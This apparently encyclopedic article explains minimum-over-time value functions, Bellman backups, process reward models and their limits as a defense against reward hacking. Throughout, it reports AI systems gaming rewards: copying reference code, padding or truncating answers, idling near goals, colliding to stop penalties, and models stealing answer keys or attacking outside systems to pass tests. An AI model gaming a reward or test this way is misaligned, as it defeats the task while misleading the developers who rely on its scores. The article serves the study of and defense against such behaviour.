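# Minimum-over-time value functions as a defense against reward hacking

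## Rewards, values and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Most methods add the scores over time and aim for the largest total. Engineers who keep aircraft and robots out of danger often use the minimum-over-time value instead, which rates a course of action by its lowest score along the way. This choice matters most when some of the scores are wrong, because training tends to find and reinforce behavior that exploits the errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

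### States, actions and values

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each moment the system, called the agent, is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one run from start to finish.

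The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment $t$ onward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A smaller $\gamma$ puts more weight on immediate rewards, as *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) explains. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received immediately, while every reward counts in full at $\gamma = 1$.

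The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Nobody has to add up whole trajectories to find it. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how expanding the return turns the definition into a recursive one, the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the best action at each point:

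$$V^*(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. For example, a warehouse robot might have three states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The run ends at the dock, so the dock has value 0.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | Drive straight to the dock | 4 | Dock |
| Aisle | Turn onto the ramp | −1 | Ramp |
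| Ramp | Drive down to the dock | 10 | Dock |

The ramp has value 10, since only one reward remains. From the aisle, driving straight is worth 4 and turning onto the ramp is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The aisle therefore has value 8, and the best policy takes the ramp.

A computer can reach the same numbers without working backward from the end. It starts by guessing 0 for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. The first pass gives the aisle a value of 4, the second gives 8, and further passes change nothing. When $\gamma$ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the same answer from any starting guess. The safety Bellman backup, which computes minimum-over-time values, has the same recursive form but takes a minimum where the ordinary equation has a plus sign.

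### Policy gradients

A large system has too many states for a table of values, so developers usually adjust the policy directly. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, look at the returns, and change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) gives the update for REINFORCE, the simplest such method:

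$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, (G_t - b(s_t)) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big]$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The bracket in front sets how far to move the parameters and whether to make the action more or less likely. The term $b(s_t)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that state, and the return minus the baseline is the advantage. Suppose the warehouse robot picks its two routes equally often, so its average return from the aisle is 6. The ramp has an advantage of +2 and the straight route −2, so the update favors the ramp. Without a baseline, updates would push up the probability of both routes, though more strongly for the ramp, and learning would be much noisier.

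*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a version of this without a separate model to estimate the baseline. For each question, the training system sampled 16 responses. The advantage of a response was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so a single success among 16 would get nearly +3.9, regardless of how the model achieved it.

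Developers of language models seldom leave the reward to act alone. They keep a copy of the model from an earlier point in training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty as the policy drifts away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

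where the second average is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets its weight. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Without the penalty, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward.

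The penalty slows this down but doesn't distinguish correct rewards from mistaken ones. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes a response about seven times as likely relative to the others, even if the point was a mistake. In DeepSeek's main runs $\beta$ was only 0.001, and the company replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This setup limits sudden changes in the policy more than its total drift from the original model.

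### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The return is usually the sum of rewards, without a discount.

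This process has an enormous number of states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Almost none of them will be in a reward model's training data, and as Pan and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy toward text further from that data.

Many methods divide the response into steps rather than single tokens. A step is a stretch of reasoning of any length, such as one line of a calculation. The state is then the prompt plus the steps so far, and the action is the whole next step. Developers often split the response at fixed markers such as "Step 1", though some methods start a new step where the model's confidence in its next token drops. The choice of where to split matters because it determines how many rewards a response receives.

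### Where rewards come from

In a game, the reward can be the score on the screen, but "be helpful" has no such number, so developers train a second model to supply one, called a learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model. In many reward models, the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person would choose. The score approximates human judgment and inherits the gaps and biases of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

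A model receives an outcome reward once, at the end of its response. Suppose a problem says that three boxes hold 12 eggs each and five eggs break, and asks how many are left. A solution earns 1 if it ends in 31 and 0 otherwise, and the earlier steps earn nothing. Solutions are easy to label this way, but the reward doesn't identify which step went wrong, and a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still gets the full reward.

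A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form, in which the PRM reads the problem and the solution so far and gives the latest step a number between 0 and 1. Human annotators labeled the steps in PRM800K, an early and influential dataset. Human labeling is expensive, so later projects turned to automatic labels. In one method, a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the correct answer becomes the step's label. This label estimates how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from that step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct, because the model may recover from a mistake or get the answer right by luck.

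PRMs also make errors. Some learn to score each step separately, and Pan and colleagues warn that these can give later steps high scores even when the first step was wrong. For example, if a solution to the egg problem begins with 3 × 12 = 38 and then correctly subtracts 5 to get 33, such a PRM might give the subtraction a high score.

A verifiable reward comes from a rule rather than a reward model. The rule might compare the final answer with a known one or run a program against a set of tests. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* used only rewards of this type, for correct answers and correct formatting. It avoided reward models because those that scored outcomes and those that scored steps had both proved open to hacking in large-scale training.

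Rule-based rewards can also be exploited. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, with an existing slow implementation as the reference. In early experiments, a small model often copied or called the reference instead of writing its own program. These responses were probably the only ones in their group to receive any reward, so the group-based advantage reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger base model, found subtler versions of the same trick, and added stricter checks that gave those responses zero reward.

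### Reward hacking

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

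where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is in fact a loss. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, while the owner would score it 1 to 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

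Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that once the robot may also choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A proxy fails this strict standard if it reverses even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never come across. The researchers make clear that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

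The proof relies on the return being a sum, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy collects it. The lowest reward on a trajectory has no such form, so the proof doesn't cover a minimum. The paper also gives a simpler argument that does, using policies that toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one to the end. The average score of such a mixture is the same weighted average of the two policies' scores, whether each trajectory is scored by its total or by its lowest reward. Taking the minimum therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable across all policies, but it can change which errors are worth exploiting and how much a policy gains from exploiting them.

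OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in the company's models to a reward used in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. When staff compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward tended to favor the responses containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and examples appeared in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training.

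The error and the behavior it produced are both clear here, but the harm was slight, and OpenAI counted words rather than measuring any loss of usefulness. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case that fits the definition more closely. The model's score from DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. Rogero (2026) describes more serious cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including models that steal answer keys and attack outside computer systems to pass tests. Rogero finds no remedy that holds up as models become more capable.

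In the warehouse example, the 10 for driving down the ramp could be an error in a learned reward, with a true value of 1. The ramp would still have the higher learned total, 8 to 4, although its true total would be −0.1. Scoring each route by its lowest reward would favor the straight route, 4 to −1, and the inflated 10 would have no effect. But if the error were instead on the turn onto the ramp, so that the learned reward there was 5 rather than −1, the ramp's lowest reward would be 5 and the minimum would pick the wrong route too. Learned rewards can go wrong in either place, so these examples don't settle whether scoring a trajectory by its minimum leaves less to exploit than scoring it by its total.

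## What the minimum changes about the incentive to exploit errors

In the warehouse example, an inflated reward changed the minimum only when it fell on the worst step of the route. The minimum therefore removes some reasons to exploit a faulty reward but adds another, because the easiest way to avoid a low score is to attempt very little.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, treat the rule for combining rewards as a design choice. They compare three paths through a toy environment and show that the best one depends on whether one takes the sum, mean or maximum of the same rewards. They propose changing this rule and leaving the reward alone, partly because redesigning a reward by hand can lead to reward hacking. The right rule depends on the task. The maximum is sensible for drug discovery, where one excellent compound can make up for many poor ones, while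 the worst outcome matters more for a self-driving car.

### How errors accumulate

Under a sum, the effect of an error depends on how often the agent collects it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

where $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. If training uses a learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the correct $R$, the error in the return is

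$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big)$$

Without a discount, an error of 0.1 that the agent collects 50 times adds 5 to its return. An agent that can return to an overrated state, or stay in it, can therefore turn a small error into a large gain. Under the minimum, repeating the error doesn't increase the gain, because a second visit to the same state doesn't change the lowest score.

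Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often maximizing the sum of an imperfect reward backfires. They generated small simulated environments, paired a random true reward with increasingly distant proxies, and optimized each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. The problem was less severe for agents with a low discount factor. The rewards were random numbers rather than models of human judgment, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real reward models fail this way.

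### Padding, compensation and brevity

Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps of an honest solution at 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. A filler step, such as restating the problem, scores 0.95 because it contains nothing wrong.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Honest solution with padding | The same, plus six fillers at 0.95 | 8.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
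| Wrong solution with padding | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, plus seven fillers at 0.95 | 8.65 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Single safe remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding a step to a solution can raise the sum or the mean of its step scores, but never the minimum. Any step with a positive score raises the sum, so six fillers nearly triple the honest solution's sum without improving the solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that training on summed step rewards made a model produce more thinking steps and fewer steps that solved the problem. A new step raises the mean only if it scores above the current average. Fillers usually do, and *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that broke simple operations into many sub-steps to raise a step average.

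Fillers can also offset a mistake under the sum or the mean. Without them, the wrong solution has a sum of 2.0, which is lower than the honest solution's. Two fillers are enough to give it the higher sum, and three are enough to give it the higher mean. Its minimum stays at 0.2 with any number of fillers.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a similar trade in a traffic simulation that rewarded a policy for the cars' average speed. Larger models learned to stop a car that was waiting to merge onto the highway. This raised the average speed, because the more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car was stuck. The lowest speed among the cars would have revealed this, although it would also drop to zero whenever a car had a good reason to stop.

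The last row of the table shows the drawback of these protections. A remark such as "let's work through this carefully" solves nothing and has the highest minimum of the four. This is because the lowest score in part of a solution is never below the lowest score in the whole. Stopping early therefore can't reduce the minimum, and it gives a higher minimum than continuing whenever the next step would have been the worst so far. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a model trained on the minimum settle on one empty sentence, which earned a perfect reward with no correct answers.

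The score of 0.95 for the remark may be accurate if the scorer is meant to find mistakes. In that case, better step scores wouldn't solve the problem, and something else has to reward finishing the task.

Leaving out a step in the middle can also raise the score. Zheng (2026) shows in *StrictPRMBench* that if the other scores stay the same, deleting a step raises the minimum only when that step had the single lowest score. In the honest solution, deleting the 0.7 step raises the minimum to 0.8, even if the argument needs that step. Some developers multiply the step scores instead, in which case deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product.

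Zheng also tested deletions on recorded sets of 32 solutions to math problems by removing one step from a solution, rescoring it and checking whether a different solution now ranked first. Across seven scoring models and two collections of problems, the top choice changed about 10 percentage points more often with the product, a common alternative, than with the minimum. The minimum is thus less sensitive to omissions than the product, at least when choosing among finished solutions. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show how far a policy would go in learning to leave things out.

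The minimum also gives no credit for steps that are better than the worst one. Every step of the honest solution could drop to 0.7 without changing its minimum, although its sum would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. Once a policy has learned to avoid serious mistakes, it has no further incentive to improve the rest of its work.

### Error bounds

Let $r_i$ be the correct score of step $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its learned score, and suppose that no learned score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. If step $j$ has the lowest correct score, then

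$$\min_i \hat r_i \;\le\; \hat r_j \;\le\; r_j + \varepsilon \;=\; \min_i r_i + \varepsilon$$

Swapping the correct and learned scores gives the same limit in the other direction, so the minimum is off by at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of steps. A sum of $n$ scores can be off by $n\varepsilon$ if every error has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.05 for the minimum and 5 for the sum. Discounting caps the sum's error at $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

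These limits also restrict how much a policy can lose by relying on the learned scores. If it picks the response with the highest learned minimum, that response's correct minimum is at most $\varepsilon$ below its learned one. The learned minimum of the best available response is also at most $\varepsilon$ below its correct one, so the correct minimum of the policy's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available.

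The mean has the same guarantee, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer the minimum to the mean. Dividing a sum by $n$ also divides its largest possible error by $n$, which leaves $\varepsilon$. For responses of equal length, the sum and the mean produce the same ranking, so the sum's larger error reflects only its larger scale. The sum is at a real disadvantage when the policy can choose the length of its response.

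The bound alone therefore gives no reason to choose the minimum over the mean. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared several rules for picking the best of many sampled solutions, and the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The paper still chose the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof, which is a reason based on the task rather than on the size of the errors.

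Both guarantees also depend on $\varepsilon$ being the largest error on any response that the policy can produce. A reward model may be within 0.05 of the correct score on almost all of its test data and still give 0.95 to some kinds of nonsense. Its $\varepsilon$ is then close to 1, and the bounds rule out almost nothing. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

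### The bias of a noisy minimum

The mean has a clearer advantage when the errors are independent random noise. Suppose that every step has the same correct score and the scorer adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. High and low errors partly cancel in the mean, whose own standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The minimum instead picks out the step with the most negative error. On average it falls below the correct score by $b_n\sigma$, where

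$$b_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from it falls below $x$. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives values for $2b_n$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws. Because the curve is symmetric, the lowest draw is expected to be $b_n$ below the average. A table from the University of Washington confirms the figure for ten steps.

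| Number of steps | Standard deviation of the mean | Average shift of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71σ | −0.56σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | −1.54σ |
| 50 | 0.14σ | −2.25σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | −2.51σ |

If the correct score is 0.8 throughout and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the average minimum is about 0.65 for a solution with ten steps and about 0.55 for one with 100 steps, even though the longer solution is no worse at any point. Taking the minimum therefore rewards the policy for shorter solutions even when the scorer is right on average. The effect is smaller when one step is clearly worse than the others, because that step almost always has the lowest score.

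The minimum does better than the mean when the quality of a solution depends on one step. Suppose one of the 100 steps contains a serious mistake and its correct score drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The mean falls by 0.006, which is less than its noise of 0.01, so the mistake is hard to detect. The minimum falls from about 0.55 to about 0.2, which is well beyond its noise of roughly 0.1. If all the steps get slightly worse instead, the mean is more reliable.

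A reward model's errors are rarely independent in this way. It usually gives the same text the same score each time, so a policy can learn which phrases the model overrates and use them again. These errors then remain in an average over many steps instead of canceling out.

### Errors the minimum cannot resist

A response has a high learned minimum exactly when all of its steps have high learned scores. A policy can therefore get a high minimum for a solution with five bad steps only if the scorer overrates all five. If the scorer overrated each bad step with probability 0.1, independently of the others, this would happen in one attempt out of 100,000. If the scores were summed instead, a few overrated steps could make up for low scores on the rest.

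When there is only one bad step, a single scoring error is enough to defeat the minimum, as it was on the turn onto the ramp. If the scorer gave the bad step in the wrong solution above 0.95 instead of 0.2, that solution's minimum would rise to 0.9, higher than the honest solution's 0.7.

The most serious case is a trajectory that the scorer overrates at every step. In the problem about three boxes of 12 eggs, five of which break, a solution might misread each box as holding ten eggs, multiply to get 30 and subtract to get 25. A scorer that checks only the arithmetic could give every step at least 0.9. It would miss the mistake at all three steps for the same reason, so taking the minimum of the scores wouldn't catch it. Neither would taking the sum or the mean.

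The scorer can also underrate sound steps. If it does this to 5% of them, about 40% of correct ten-step solutions contain at least one underrated step. A single such error can sharply lower a solution's minimum score while barely changing its mean. Over many training rounds, the policy may learn to avoid the type of step that triggers these errors, even when a problem calls for it.

A policy that decides where its steps begin and end can also combine a weak claim with several sound ones in a single long step, so that the weak claim never gets its own score.

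### Agents that stop short of the goal

People often value something only because it leads to something else. A learned reward function can wrongly encode such a means as an end and reward an agent for being nearly finished. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can go.

The agent begins in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $p$ and takes the agent to an instrumental goal with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there for any number of steps or continue to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The objective is the long-run average reward per step, so time spent in a state counts much as it does under a sum.

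The best policy keeps completing the cycle, and Marklund and colleagues calculate its average reward as $p(M-1)/(1+2p)$. For example, with $M = 100$ and $p = 0.01$, a cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is $M/20 = 5$ instead of −1. Staying at the instrumental goal forever then has a learned average of 5 per step, compared with 1.03 for completing the cycle. But the true average for staying there is −1, the lowest of any policy.

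| Policy, starting in the common state | True average | Learned average | True minimum | Learned minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep completing the cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

The standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can cause this kind of error. It assumes that people choose between two pieces of behavior by adding up the rewards in each, but in practice people also consider where each piece leaves the agent and what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. With longer pieces of behavior, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

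Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbs to the top rung of a ladder and stays there instead of getting a key. In *Private Eye*, it moves back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding. Marklund and colleagues caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their exact definition of the error.

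A minimum would remove the reward for each extra moment on the ladder or at the instrumental goal, but it wouldn't get the agent to finish. In the three-state example, every policy that starts in the common state has a learned minimum of 0, so the agent has no incentive to complete the full cycle. Once the agent is at the instrumental goal, staying has a higher minimum than continuing, because the lowest score from then on is 5 if it stays and continuing eventually leads back to 0.

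Correcting the reward wouldn't help. Even with the true rewards, an agent gets the highest minimum by never leaving the common state, because any progress requires a step with a reward of −1. The task requires accepting this small penalty for a large gain, but the gain doesn't raise the minimum.

### A robot arm that collided on purpose

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) describes a case in which the agent gained by ending a task early. Weihing and Eivazi trained simulated robot arms to move to a target and stay there for the rest of a 125-step, five-second episode. A collision ended the episode but had no separate penalty. They expected the loss of future rewards to be enough of a deterrent. In their best setup, one type of arm reached the target in 96.1% of episodes.

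Weihing and Eivazi also tried penalizing acceleration to make the movements smoother. A small penalty reduced average acceleration by up to 12%, though it slowed learning at first. With a larger penalty, the agent learned to collide immediately, because ending the episode stopped negative rewards from accumulating. They left the penalty out of their other experiments.

The collision increased the agent's return by ending the episode before more penalties accumulated. Suppose that the penalty brought the reward to −0.2 at every step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.97, a full episode would have a return of about −6.5, while a collision on the first step would have a return of −0.2. This incentive did not depend on a mistake in a learned reward, because the designers wrote the reward by hand.

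Switching to the minimum would give both episodes a score of −0.2, so the collision would lose its advantage but still score as well as finishing the task. In real episodes the penalties vary, and a longer episode has more chances to include a large one, so the early collision might still score higher.

The minimum helps once the collision itself has a low score. If a collision scores −1, every episode that contains one has a minimum of −1 or lower, so a safe episode at −0.2 per step is better however long it lasts. A collision penalty could also work with the sum, but it would have to outweigh the total penalty the arm avoids by stopping, which is about 6.3 in this example and more with longer episodes or less discounting. With the minimum, the collision only has to score lower than the worst moment of ordinary movement.

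## The safety Bellman backup and its convergence

A low score for collisions helps the robot arm avoid them only if its values reflect future collisions. An arm swinging quickly toward a table may be unable to stop in time even though its current score is still good. Control engineers handle this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the highest minimum score over time that any control can achieve from each state.

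### Safe sets and grids

The method starts with a margin function $l(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign inside the obstacle. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the best available trajectory:

$$V(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; l(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The safe set contains every state whose value is at least zero, meaning that some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. It is usually smaller than the set of states with a positive margin. For example, a car that approaches a wall at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop. At 15 meters from the wall, its margin is 15 and its value is 5. At 8 meters, its margin is 8 but its value is −2, because it is 2 meters short of the distance it needs to stop.

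Engineers often add a disturbance $d$, such as wind, and treat it as an opponent that tries to cause a failure. In the version that Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, describe, the opponent can respond to the controller's current action but can't foresee later ones. If $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, the value in continuous time satisfies

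$$0 = \min\Big\{\, l(s) - V(s,t), \;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d) \Big\}$$

Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. The first is zero when the worst moment is now, and the second is zero when it is still ahead. In the second case, the value stays constant as the system follows its best course.

The usual way to solve this equation is to divide the state space into a grid and calculate a value at each point. Akametalu and colleagues used a grid of 161 by 161 points, or about 26,000, for a system with only a position and a speed. The same spacing in six dimensions would need 17 trillion points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six dimensions, which rules out most robots with several joints. Grid methods also need a model of how the system moves.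 Reinforcement learning can avoid the need for both the grid and the model, provided that the value has a Bellman equation that training can solve.

### The undiscounted backup

To find such an equation, separate the current margin from the later ones:

$$V(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \min\Big\{ l(s), \; \min_{t \ge 1} l(s_t) \Big\} = \min\Big\{ l(s), \; \max_a V(s') \Big\}$$

The second step works because the agent's choices can't change $l(s)$, so the maximum affects only the later margins. By definition, $V(s')$ is the highest minimum margin the agent can achieve from the next state onward, and substituting it gives the safety Bellman backup. The derivation assumes that each action leads to one definite next state, because with random outcomes, averaging before or after taking the minimum can change the result.

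Value iteration with this backup can start from $V_0 = l$. After $n$ passes, $V_n(s)$ is the highest achievable minimum margin over the next $n$ steps, so each pass accounts for failures one step further away. With finitely many states, the values are correct after enough passes.

The starting point matters, however. Take a parked robot with a single state of margin 1 and a single action that leaves it there. Its true value is 1, but the equation is

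$$V = \min\{1, V\}$$

and every number up to 1 is a solution. A starting guess of 5 drops to 1 on the first pass, while a guess of −5 stays at −5 forever and marks a perfectly safe robot as doomed. Guesses of −5 and −3 remain 2 apart however often the backup runs, so the backup isn't a contraction. As Akametalu and colleagues point out, the problem extends beyond this example. In any system, assigning every state the same number below the lowest possible margin solves the equation.

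An engineer who has a model and can compute values on a grid can avoid the false solutions by starting from $l$. In a learning system, the estimates start out arbitrary and pick up errors during training. If errors push the values too low around a loop of safe states, each update can set a state's value from the next state's low value, so further updates may never raise them.

### The discounted backup

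Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discount factor $\gamma$ to remove the false solutions:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(s), \; \max_a V(s') \Big\}$$

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, it ends immediately and the score is the current margin. For the parked robot, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma \min\{1, V\}$, whose only solution is $V = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial guess of −5 rises to −4.4 on the first pass and −3.86 on the second, and the error shrinks by a tenth each time.

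To prove that this works for any system, let $V$ and $W$ be two sets of estimates, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them at any state.

1. The best next values under $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $D$, because taking a maximum over the same actions can't increase the largest difference.
2. Capping both numbers at the same margin $l(s)$ can't move them further apart, so the two minimums also differ by at most $D$.
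3. The term $(1-\gamma)\,l(s)$ is the same for both and cancels, while the factor $\gamma$ multiplies what remains. The updated estimates therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$.

The backup is thus a contraction for any $\gamma$ below 1, so value iteration converges to a single solution from any starting point, as it does with the ordinary Bellman equation. After $n$ passes, the largest error is at most $\gamma^n$ times its initial value. The size of the change from one pass to the next also bounds the remaining error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if a further pass would change no value by more than 0.001, every value is already within 0.1 of the solution.

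Contraction also lets an agent learn the values without a model. In tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts that number a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{ l(s), \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big\} - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The estimates converge under the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against exact and numerical solutions, then used neural networks for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. More recent work, such as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for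 Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), still uses a discounted contraction to justify learning safety values for vehicles.

None of this makes the margin function correct. If a learned margin is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, the discounted value is also off by at most $\varepsilon$, as was the minimum of the step scores in the previous section. But if the learned margin is high in a failure state, value iteration still converges, but to a value that does not reflect the failure.

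### Failures too far ahead

The discount has a cost even when every margin is correct. Consider a path where the margin is 1 at every step until a certain failure, $k$ steps ahead, with a margin of −1. The failed state has value −1. One step earlier, the value is $(1-\gamma) + \gamma(-1) = 1 - 2\gamma$. Two steps earlier, it is $(1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-2\gamma) = 1 - 2\gamma^2$, and in general

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$$

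The true value is −1 for every $k$, but the discounted value turns positive once $\gamma^k$ falls below one half. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens at 69 steps. The robot arm in the previous section took 25 steps per second, so a collision that was sure to happen in about 2.8 seconds would look safe.

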